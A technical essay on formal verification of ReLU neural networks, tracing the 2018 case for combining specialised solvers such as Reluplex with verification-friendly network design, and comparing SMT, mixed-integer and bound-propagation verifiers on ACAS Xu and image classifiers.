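# Two routes to verifying deep networks: better solvers and networks designed to be verified

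## The verification problem and the argument for two routes

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it does not. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The difference matters most when a network controls something dangerous. One much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017), such simulations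 cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour between the points tried. Such faults do occur in otherwise accurate networks, which can give a wrong answer after a slight change to an input, sometimes one chosen by an attacker.

Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, and the amount can grow very fast with the size of the network. One can try to reduce it by writing better verification programs or by building networks that are easier to verify. In 2018 a group from Intel Labs and Stanford University argued for doing both at once.

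### What a verifier has to decide

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as a triple (A, b, f) that maps x to f(Ax + b), and a network as the composition of its layers. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, fit the same definition with many of the weights set to zero. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Some layers, usually including the last, have no activation function and output Ax + b.

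A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs, and a property P that the output should have. The claim is that f(x) has property P for every x in X. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f(x) lacks P. A verifier (also called a solver here) is a program that tries either to prove the claim or to produce a counterexample. Many verifiers search for an input in X whose output violates P, and they prove the claim if they can show that no such input exists.

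Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and very slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. The input set is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and the property is one inequality on one output. Someone who understands collision avoidance has to write this specification, and Albarghouthi is among those who think specifying a property is harder than verifying it.

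Local robustness needs much less domain knowledge, which is a large part of why researchers study it more than any other property. A classifier is locally robust at an input c, such as a photograph, with perturbation radius ε if it assigns the same class to c and to every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. For a photograph, this means that all the pixels can change at once, each by any amount up to ε, without changing the predicted class. To verify this, one shows that the original class scores higher than every other class throughout this box of inputs.

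Local robustness concerns one input. It gives no guarantee about other inputs, and a robust network can still give the same wrong answer for an input and everything near it. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs. To check it, a verifier must analyze two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs, and can't limit the search to a small input region. In 2017 they could prove it only for small networks. Bollig lists other properties that fit the general scheme, such as fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same decision) and the equivalence of a large network and a smaller replacement. Most of the evidence on scaling, however, is about local robustness.

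A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. In practice, the choice is often between a complete verifier that may run for days and an incomplete one that takes a second but sometimes answers "unknown". Soundness also depends on how the verifier models the network. Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network proved robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust once rounding is taken into account.

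### Why the cases multiply

Without activation functions, a network would be a single linear map. Checking a linear property of a linear map over a box is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With ReLUs, the problem is no longer a linear program, because each ReLU is one linear function for negative inputs (zero) and another for positive inputs (the identity).

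Only some ReLUs make verification harder. If a neuron's input keeps one sign over the whole input set, the neuron is stable, and a verifier can replace it with zero or the identity without losing exactness. If the input can take both signs, the neuron is unstable, and an exact verifier may have to treat the active and inactive cases as separate subproblems. N unstable neurons give up to 2^N combinations of cases. Each combination leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations.

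Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. If all were unstable, there would be 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these combinations are contradictory, and a solver that detects the contradictions early can skip them. According to Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems*, this kind of pruning cut the work on one 300-neuron network to about a million (2^20) cases.

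The difficulty of verification depends as much on the size of the input set as on the network. Nearly every neuron may be stable in a tiny box around an input, but more of them can change sign as the box grows. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs and five radii. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. A claim that a method scales to a certain number of neurons therefore means little without the radius.

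Probably no algorithm can avoid the blow-up in the worst case. Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all instances of them in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and a single output.

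Their repaired proof also implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is capped, however many purely linear neurons there are. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances. Real networks may be much easier to verify, and both routes depend on that.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

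- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The property to verify is y ≤ 2.5. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four cases.

| h1 | h2 | Output y in this case | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

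The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x1 = 1, so the property holds. A complete verifier could prove this just as the table does, by solving four subproblems.

Interval arithmetic takes much less computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the layers and never splits a case. The inputs of both neurons lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], and their sum y lies in [0, 4]. The bound is sound, since y never exceeds 4. But 4 is greater than 2.5, so the calculation neither proves nor refutes the property. Interval arithmetic would also give an upper bound of 4 if the property were y ≤ 1.5, which is false (the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 2), and again it would neither prove nor refute it.

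The slack arises because intervals cannot express the relation between h1 and h2. h1 can reach 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 can reach 2 only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. The interval method gives each neuron its own interval and does not record that both depend on x2. Albarghouthi calls the method "non-relational" for this reason. In a deep network, the same loss of information recurs layer after layer.

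A smaller input set makes the problem easier in a different way. Let x1 range over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [−0.5, 0.5]. Then neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can be negative, so both neurons are stable and y = 2·x1 everywhere in the set. Neither neuron needs to be split, and the exact maximum of y is 2 because x1 is at most 1.

### The argument of 2018

In 2018, general-purpose tools could not verify networks of anywhere near a useful size. The standard approach was to translate the network and the property into a formula for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true when its parts are statements of some theory, such as inequalities in linear arithmetic. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), the Intel and Stanford group, estimated that until recently this technique could handle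 fewer than ten neurons, while practical use would need thousands or more. Katz and colleagues had given a slightly higher limit the year before, of one hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons.

The collaboration itself was young. Kuper, then at Intel Labs, described it in a two-part blog post, *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017): Intel had begun a few months earlier to sponsor and work with the Stanford team, which was extending automated verification tools to networks in safety-critical systems. The Stanford team's solver, Reluplex, had already verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The 2018 paper is three pages long and calls itself a work-in-progress report, so one should not expect much proof in it. Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

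1. Activation functions cause most of the cost of verification.
2. A solver with a built-in notion of the ReLU can avoid much of this cost.
3. The design of the network also changes the cost.
4. The design choices that lower the cost are often desirable anyway, because they make a network faster, smaller or less power-hungry.
5. Therefore better solvers and friendlier networks complement each other, and one should pursue both.

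Both theory and experiment supported the claim about activation functions. Kuper and colleagues wrote that these functions move the problem, in some cases, "from P to NP", which is the step from linear programming to an NP-complete problem described above. Sälzer and Lange's corollary later made this more precise by tying the difficulty to the number of ReLUs rather than the size of the network as such. Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a general linear programming solver, on eight queries about ACAS Xu networks with a four-hour limit. It answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, those three were the only ones that needed no case split.

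Activation functions make verification hard, but a network needs them to learn anything beyond a linear function. Later evidence would support the premise that they cause the difficulty if, among networks of equal size, running times rose with the number of unstable neurons. It would count against the premise if, on very large networks, verifiers spent most of their effort computing bounds and hardly got as far as splitting cases.

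The group could cite Reluplex as evidence that specialised solvers help. It postpones case splits and often avoids them. Reluplex solved all eight test queries, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each. Of four general SMT solvers run on the same eight queries, two solved none and the other two solved two each. The margin is impressive, but the test covered only two networks, and the queries were simple ones that all had a solution, so the solvers only had to find an input and never had to prove that none exists. Reluplex did go on to prove several harder properties, but the other solvers were not run on those. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions, where Reluplex used faster floating-point numbers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the arithmetic. A fairer test would run many solvers on many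 shared problems, with both true and false properties.

Kuper and colleagues drew from Reluplex the general lesson that one should not treat SMT solvers as black boxes. They compared this approach with domain-specific programming languages, whose compilers can optimise well because programmers express what they want at a high level. For Kuper, who came to verification from programming languages, this was the main attraction. If a programmer applies one operation to a whole array, the compiler can run the pieces in parallel, but a loop over single elements makes that option harder to detect. Similarly, a general solver treats a ReLU written as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0" as one disjunction among hundreds. If the ReLU is written as ReLU(z, h), a specialised solver can use its known behaviour to delay splitting it into cases, and may not need to split it at all. The analogy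 explains why specialisation might help, but it doesn't show that a theory of ReLUs inside an SMT solver is the best form of it. A quite different kind of dedicated verifier would support the case for specialisation equally well.

There was less evidence for the advice on network design. Kuper and colleagues made suggestions about a network's size, shape, activation functions and numerical precision, and about dividing one network into a family of smaller ones. They based the advice about shape on "initial experiments" and gave no figures. Design almost certainly matters in some way, if only because a network with fewer ReLUs has fewer cases. Experiments are needed to show whether these particular choices make verification easier, and some later theoretical results give reason for caution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for ReLU networks only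 four neurons wide, so a narrow shape alone does not remove the worst case. For networks with low-precision numbers, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verification against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete. Neither result reveals much about typical networks. Testing the design choices on those would require a fixed solver, a fixed property and pairs of networks that differ in one design choice and are about equally accurate.

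The premise that developers often want verification-friendly designs for other reasons is a claim about incentives. Few developers will give up speed or accuracy for the sake of a proof, but many will end up with a verifiable network by accident if it is also the more efficient one. This happened with ACAS Xu. Its developers split one network into 45 because of hardware constraints and lookup time, with no thought of verification, and the split made each piece easier to verify. Kuper and colleagues hoped for the same from pruning and compression, which engineers use to fit networks onto small devices. They also suggested that hardware built to run low-precision networks might speed up their verification, though Kuper called this pure speculation. They conceded that a smaller network may be less accurate. I would take that concession seriously, because the premise could fail if the networks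 that are easiest to verify turn out to be markedly worse at their task. Developers would then have to be persuaded to accept the worse performance.

The conclusion is less certain than the premises because "complement" can mean two things. The modest reading is that each route helps on its own and neither interferes with the other, which follows more or less directly from the premises. The stronger reading is that the gains accumulate, so that a better solver helps as much on a network designed to be verified as on an ordinary one. This doesn't follow, because a network could be so easy to verify that interval arithmetic settles every question and a more sophisticated solver adds nothing. Design choices that helped the solvers of 2018 might also make no difference to later ones. Testing the stronger reading requires running both old and new solvers on both kinds of network, and the 2018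 paper reports no such experiment.

### The same two fronts in 2021

Three years later, Albarghouthi made the same division in a textbook, without the group's interest in promoting a particular solver. By then, verifiers that encode the network exactly had handled networks with around 100,000 ReLUs. Albarghouthi called this a triumph given the hardness of the problem, but noted that these networks were small compared with those in use and thought it unclear how much further the technology would go. In Albarghouthi's view, progress would require both networks that are easier to verify, preferably with fewer ReLUs, and better algorithms inside the solvers.

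A hundred thousand ReLUs is well beyond the thousands that Kuper and colleagues had asked for. But the figure counts all ReLUs, not just unstable ones, so it doesn't show how many cases the solvers had to handle. The figure alone also doesn't show how much of the advance came from the solvers and how much from networks that happened to suit them.

Albarghouthi also described how the two routes are connected, which the 2018 paper had not done. The encoding is slow to solve because each ReLU adds a disjunction, but a stable ReLU doesn't need one. A solver can therefore use quick, approximate methods to find stable ReLUs before it starts splitting cases, and training can be biased so that most ReLUs become stable. In the small example above, the approximate methods would find no stable ReLUs on the full input box, because both neurons are unstable there. A network trained to have stable ReLUs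 would have had different weights.

The notable addition to the design advice of 2018 is changing the training objective so that the finished weights are easier to reason about. That advice covered a network's architecture, meaning its size, the arrangement of its layers, and the functions and numbers it uses. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how many of their neurons are unstable, so comparing architectures alone could miss much of what the second route offers.

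## Solvers with a built-in theory of ReLUs

The better solvers that Kuper and colleagues called for in 2018 were SMT solvers, and their one worked example was Reluplex. Reluplex comes from a long tradition in software verification, and what it adds is easiest to see by comparing it with an ordinary SMT solver.

### Two solvers in one

An SMT solver has two parts. The SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a formula of pure logic. The theory solver handles one kind of constraint, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. The standard way to join them is called DPLL(T), after the inventors of the classic SAT search (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) and T for "theory". The SAT solver works on a skeleton of the formula in which a letter replaces each inequality. It makes some letters true, works out what follows, and passes the corresponding inequalities to the theory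 solver. If these contradict each other, the SAT solver backs up and tries another combination. If they have a common solution and the skeleton is satisfied, the search ends.

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear constraints that must all hold together, so the SAT solver only has choices to make about the ReLUs. For their comparison with general SMT solvers, Katz and colleagues used the eager encoding, which writes each ReLU as an if-then-else on the neuron's input z and output h. This gives the SAT solver one two-way choice per neuron and no information about which choices matter.

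Reluplex moves the ReLU into the theory as the constraint ReLU(z, h), which makes the whole query a plain conjunction. The SAT solver has nothing to decide until the theory solver can't make further progress and passes it a case split on a particular neuron. This is called splitting on demand.

### Repair first, split later

The theory solver in Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps all the equations true but allows variables to be outside their bounds, then corrects them one at a time. Each correction may push another variable out of bounds, but with a suitable rule for choosing variables, the process always ends, either with every variable in bounds or with a proof that this is impossible. Reluplex also treats z and h as separate variables, so h need not equal ReLU(z) until the end.

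Take the small network from before, with z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + h2, and both inputs between −1 and 1. The property y ≤ 1.5 is false, so a search for an input with y ≥ 1.5 should succeed. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 should be 0 |
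| Repair the pair by raising z1; x1 follows | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 to compensate | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 should be 0.5 |
| Repair the pair by raising h2; y follows | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The run ends with a genuine counterexample, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, without having to split into cases by whether either neuron was active.

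Repairs can also loop, with each fix undoing an earlier one. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits a neuron once its count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues found by trial that a threshold of five worked well. The procedure must finish because there are finitely many neurons to split.

When a property is true, the query has no solution, so repairs alone cannot settle it. Reluplex also tightens bounds as it goes. Suppose the query requires y ≥ 2.5. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 for the sum to reach 2.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so h1 = z1 and h2 = z2. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the query has no solution. This proof needs no case analysis, unlike the hand proof in the previous section, which went through four cases.

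On real networks, bound tightening can remove most splits, though usually not all. Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. They also made the solver skip irrelevant splits when it backtracks. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that depends only on the first five, it can undo the last three at once.

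Reluplex gives up some certainty for speed by using floating-point numbers, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. The program measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots (simplex's basic step) and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues said that these checks raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

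The ACAS Xu networks became the standard test for this kind of solver. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. The 300 ReLUs are arranged in six layers of 50. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

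Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on one network and some on nearly all the networks. The times below are totals for the finished cases.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
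| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
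| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex was run on 171 pairs of property and network. It proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 open, in about ten days of computing. The first property took about 37,000 splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations. The property about strong turns, which Reluplex could not settle, covers almost the whole input space of its network.

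The 35 networks that sometimes rated "clear of conflict" worst had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the specification was too strict. The counterexample after "weak left", however, was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

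Fifty hours is a long time to verify one property of one 300-neuron network, but most of these proofs covered large regions of the input space. That is harder than proving local robustness, and nobody had done it before on networks of this size.

### Learning from dead ends

Reluplex uses a contradiction to decide how far to backtrack. A solver can also store the contradiction and reuse it. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, accounts for much of the speed of modern SAT solvers.

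The example network illustrates such a clause. Suppose a solver without Reluplex's bound tightening searches for y ≥ 2.5 by splitting. It first assumes that h2 is active, then that h1 is inactive. Then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. The solver could record that this pair of phases is impossible, but the argument doesn't depend on the phase of h2, so it can record the shorter clause that h1 must be active. When the solver later tries the inactive case of h2, h1 is already fixed as active, and the solver skips a branch.

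A learned clause thus rules out a particular combination of phases for certain neurons. Shorter clauses are more valuable because they rule out more of the search space. With n unstable neurons, a clause that names k of them excludes 2^(n−k) of the 2^n combinations. A clause about one neuron halves the search space, while one about thirty neurons excludes less than a billionth of it.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, a solver that learns clauses, in the same year as Reluplex. In Planet, a SAT solver chooses the neurons' phases directly, and a linear programming solver checks whether each partial choice is still possible. When it isn't, Planet looks for a small set of phases that conflict. It allows every phase constraint to be violated, minimises the total violation, makes the most violated constraint strict again, and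 repeats until the strict constraints contradict each other. It then forms the clause from those constraints. Unlike Reluplex, Planet also directly supports max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that outputs the largest of several values.

Planet's other contribution has probably mattered more. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, Ehlers bounded the output from above by a straight line:

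h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this confines the pair (z, h) to a triangle, the tightest shape that linear constraints can give for one neuron considered alone. In the example network l = −2 and u = 2, so h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ x1 + 2, hence y ≤ 3. The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic gave a looser bound of 4 because it ignores the connection between the two neurons, which the triangles partly preserve.

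Ehlers tried Planet on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. In 107 seconds, it proved that no change of up to 8% in the brightness of the inner pixels could make the network classify a certain 3 as a 4. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours, and the learned clauses in its log were long, which meant they excluded very little.

Later solvers developed both ideas. Marabou, Reluplex's successor from many of the same researchers, still splits on ReLU phases but also propagates bounds through the layers at each step of the search. Other work still starts from the original algorithm, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, comes closest to a modern SAT solver. It represents each neuron's phase as a Boolean variable and runs a full conflict-driven search over these variables. When it reaches a contradiction,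 it traces the decisions that caused it, stores the resulting clause, and jumps back to the decision that the clause overturns. Its theory solver works mainly by bounding the network's output under the phases chosen so far, whereas Reluplex repairs an assignment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists NeuralSAT in fourth place, so the SMT line is still competitive, though NeuralSAT's theory solver has little in common with Reluplex's from 2017.

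A solver normally discards its clauses when a query ends. This is wasteful when the next query is nearly the same, as in a search for the largest radius at which a network is robust. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, worked out when a solver may keep them. If the new query has the same network, an input set inside the old one, and the same bad outputs or fewer, then any combination of phases that was impossible before is still impossible. A larger input set or more bad outputs can make such a combination possible. In the example network, "h1 must be active" remains true for y ≥ 2.5 on any smaller box, but not if the inputs may range from −2 to 2, because x1 = 1 and x2 = −2 make h1 inactive and y = 3.

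Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tried it on three tasks:

- **Finding the robustness radius** of 1,000 images of digits. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Verifying conditions for a spacecraft docking controller**, where the solver cuts the input box in half whenever it runs out of time and tries again. On 491 queries the average fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
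- **Explaining the classification of traffic signs** by finding a small set of pixels that fixes the answer. The final sets hardly shrank, from 849 to 844 pixels on average, though the solver reached small sets somewhat sooner.

The second figure leaves out 189 queries that needed no splitting, but each took under five seconds, so including them would barely change the ratio. The third result covers 70 of 1,000 images because the other 930 produced no conflicts to reuse.

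These gains are useful, and the method takes little work to add to other solvers, but the gains are small compared with the hundredfold or thousandfold differences between solvers elsewhere in this field. Inherited clauses had an effect only about eight times per image in the first task and about twice per query in the second. Even with them, Marabou failed to determine the radius for more than 80% of the images.

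### How much is due to the theory?

Researchers using a general-purpose solver beat Reluplex by a wide margin, and this is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the 2018 case for building ReLUs into the solver.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and replaced the ReLU with four inequalities:

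h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force h to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in logistics and scheduling. Tjeng and colleagues passed it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that has no theory of ReLUs. Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an input that makes a digit classifier give a particular wrong answer.

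The comparison has weaknesses. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the two programs did not run side by side. The networks were tiny, with two or three layers of 20 neurons. Reluplex also used a free linear programming library, GLPK, which is much slower than Gurobi. But a factor of 100 to 1,000 is too large for these weaknesses alone to explain.

It is also puzzling, since Gurobi had done badly in the 2017 tests of Katz and colleagues. The encodings explain much of the difference. Katz and colleagues also used 0/1 variables, but with one very large constant in place of the bounds l and u that Tjeng and colleagues used. Both encodings are correct, but a mixed-integer solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, and the bound it gets this way depends on the constants. For the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 give y ≤ 3, the same as Planet's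 triangle. With a constant of 1,000, the bound is y ≤ 1,001, which is useless, and the solver has to reach an answer by splitting unless it finds better bounds itself.

Tjeng and colleagues put most of their effort into these bounds. Their program first runs interval arithmetic through the layers. Neurons that this shows to be stable need no 0/1 variable. Only for the others does the program solve linear programs to get tighter bounds, and it stops as soon as a neuron proves stable, because a better bound would then gain nothing. They then removed one ingredient at a time, on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs trained for provable robustness:

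| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs for every neuron, without the interval step first | 7.8 s |
| Bounds computed for all possible images instead of the small box around one image | 58 s |
| One symmetric constant per neuron instead of separate l and u | 4,598 s |

The last change alone slowed verification by a factor of 1,300. Replacing Gurobi with another solver had a much smaller effect. The mean time was 19 seconds with the free solver Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK, though GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images. In the complete version, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. For over 95% of the images, Gurobi did not have to branch at all.

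This also explains how an exact verifier could handle 100,000 ReLUs so early. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs, but on average only about 1,900 of them were possibly unstable for a given image. The network classified small colour photographs and got 73% of its test images wrong.

Ehlers had seen the same effect on a smaller scale. On 500 queries about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles, both Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical. Once Ehlers gave them Planet's linear constraints, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

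A defender of the 2018 argument could reply that the bounds were themselves domain knowledge. Gurobi has no built-in information that the problem is a stack of layers through which intervals can be pushed, or that the sign of a neuron's input is what matters. Tjeng and colleagues supplied both, and they credit their "knowledge of the non-linearities" for part of the saving. I think the reply is right, but it supports only the broader form of the premise. Kuper and colleagues concluded that the solver should not be treated as a black box, whereas Tjeng and colleagues treated Gurobi as one and used their knowledge to prepare the problem. Specialisation clearly helps, but it need not take the form of a new theory inside an SMT solver.

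The mixed-integer approach did not win everywhere either. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran several solvers on one machine, with a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex solved 79% of 188 ACAS Xu properties, more than any other existing method, including Gurobi with a mixed-integer encoding and bounds from Planet's triangles. Planet found no counterexamples to the false properties, since it recognises a solution only after fixing the phase of every neuron. A likely reason for the reversal is the size of the input sets. In a small box around an image, bounds computed in advance are tight and fix the phase of most neurons. ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance and angle, so the bounds start loose, and it helps to keep tightening them during the search, as Reluplex does.

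That leaves open how much lazy splitting contributes to Reluplex's performance. Katz and colleagues called bound tightening "extremely useful" but did not report times without it, so its contribution can't be separated from that of lazy splitting. Bunel and colleagues included their own method in the same comparison, which recomputed the bounds after every split. It solved 98% of the properties within half the time limit, with no theory of ReLUs in the 2018 sense. It took about six times as long as Reluplex on each subproblem, but needed to solve far fewer of them because its bounds were better.

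## Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues beat Reluplex on the ACAS Xu properties with an early form of branch and bound, and the strongest verifiers still work this way. The verifier first computes a safe bound on the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, usually on the phase of one unstable neuron, and bounds each half separately. These bounds tend to be tighter because the split neuron is linear in each half. The verifier keeps splitting the unproved parts until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

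Branch and bound can also cut the input box in half instead of splitting a neuron. This works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but badly for image networks, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time it takes to bound one. Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem, which kept the number of subproblems low but made each one slow to bound. From about 2020, a group of researchers around Huan Zhang instead made bounding so fast that a verifier could handle hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

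### Two lines for each neuron

Take an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and output h = ReLU(z). Ehlers's triangle confines h with three linear constraints. Bound propagation uses only two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound. The slopes 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Because there is only one line above and one below, a verifier can replace the neuron with a linear expression and continue with ordinary algebra.

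CROWN, a method from 2018, does this backwards, from the output to the input. To find an upper bound it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. Stable neurons need no approximation.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it, and collect the terms.
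4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a single linear function w·x + d that the output never exceeds on the input set. Over a box with centre c and radius ε, its largest value is w·c + d + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged. The lines depend on the "intermediate bounds" l and u, which CROWN finds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output of a shorter network.

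In the small network of the previous sections, y = h1 + h2, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both h1 and h2 have positive weights in y, so CROWN uses only their upper lines and gives the same bound as the triangles, y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The x2 terms, with weights ½ and −½, cancel during the substitution. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it replaces each expression with a numeric range before adding them.

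### Choosing the slopes

The slope α does not affect that upper bound, but it does affect the lower bound. If both neurons use the same slope, then y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2α·x1. Over the full input box, a slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, a slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1, and a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. If x1 can only range from 0.1 to 1, a slope of 1 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0.2, and a slope of 0 gives only y ≥ 0. The best slope depends on the input set and, in a deep network, also on all the weights between the neuron and the output.

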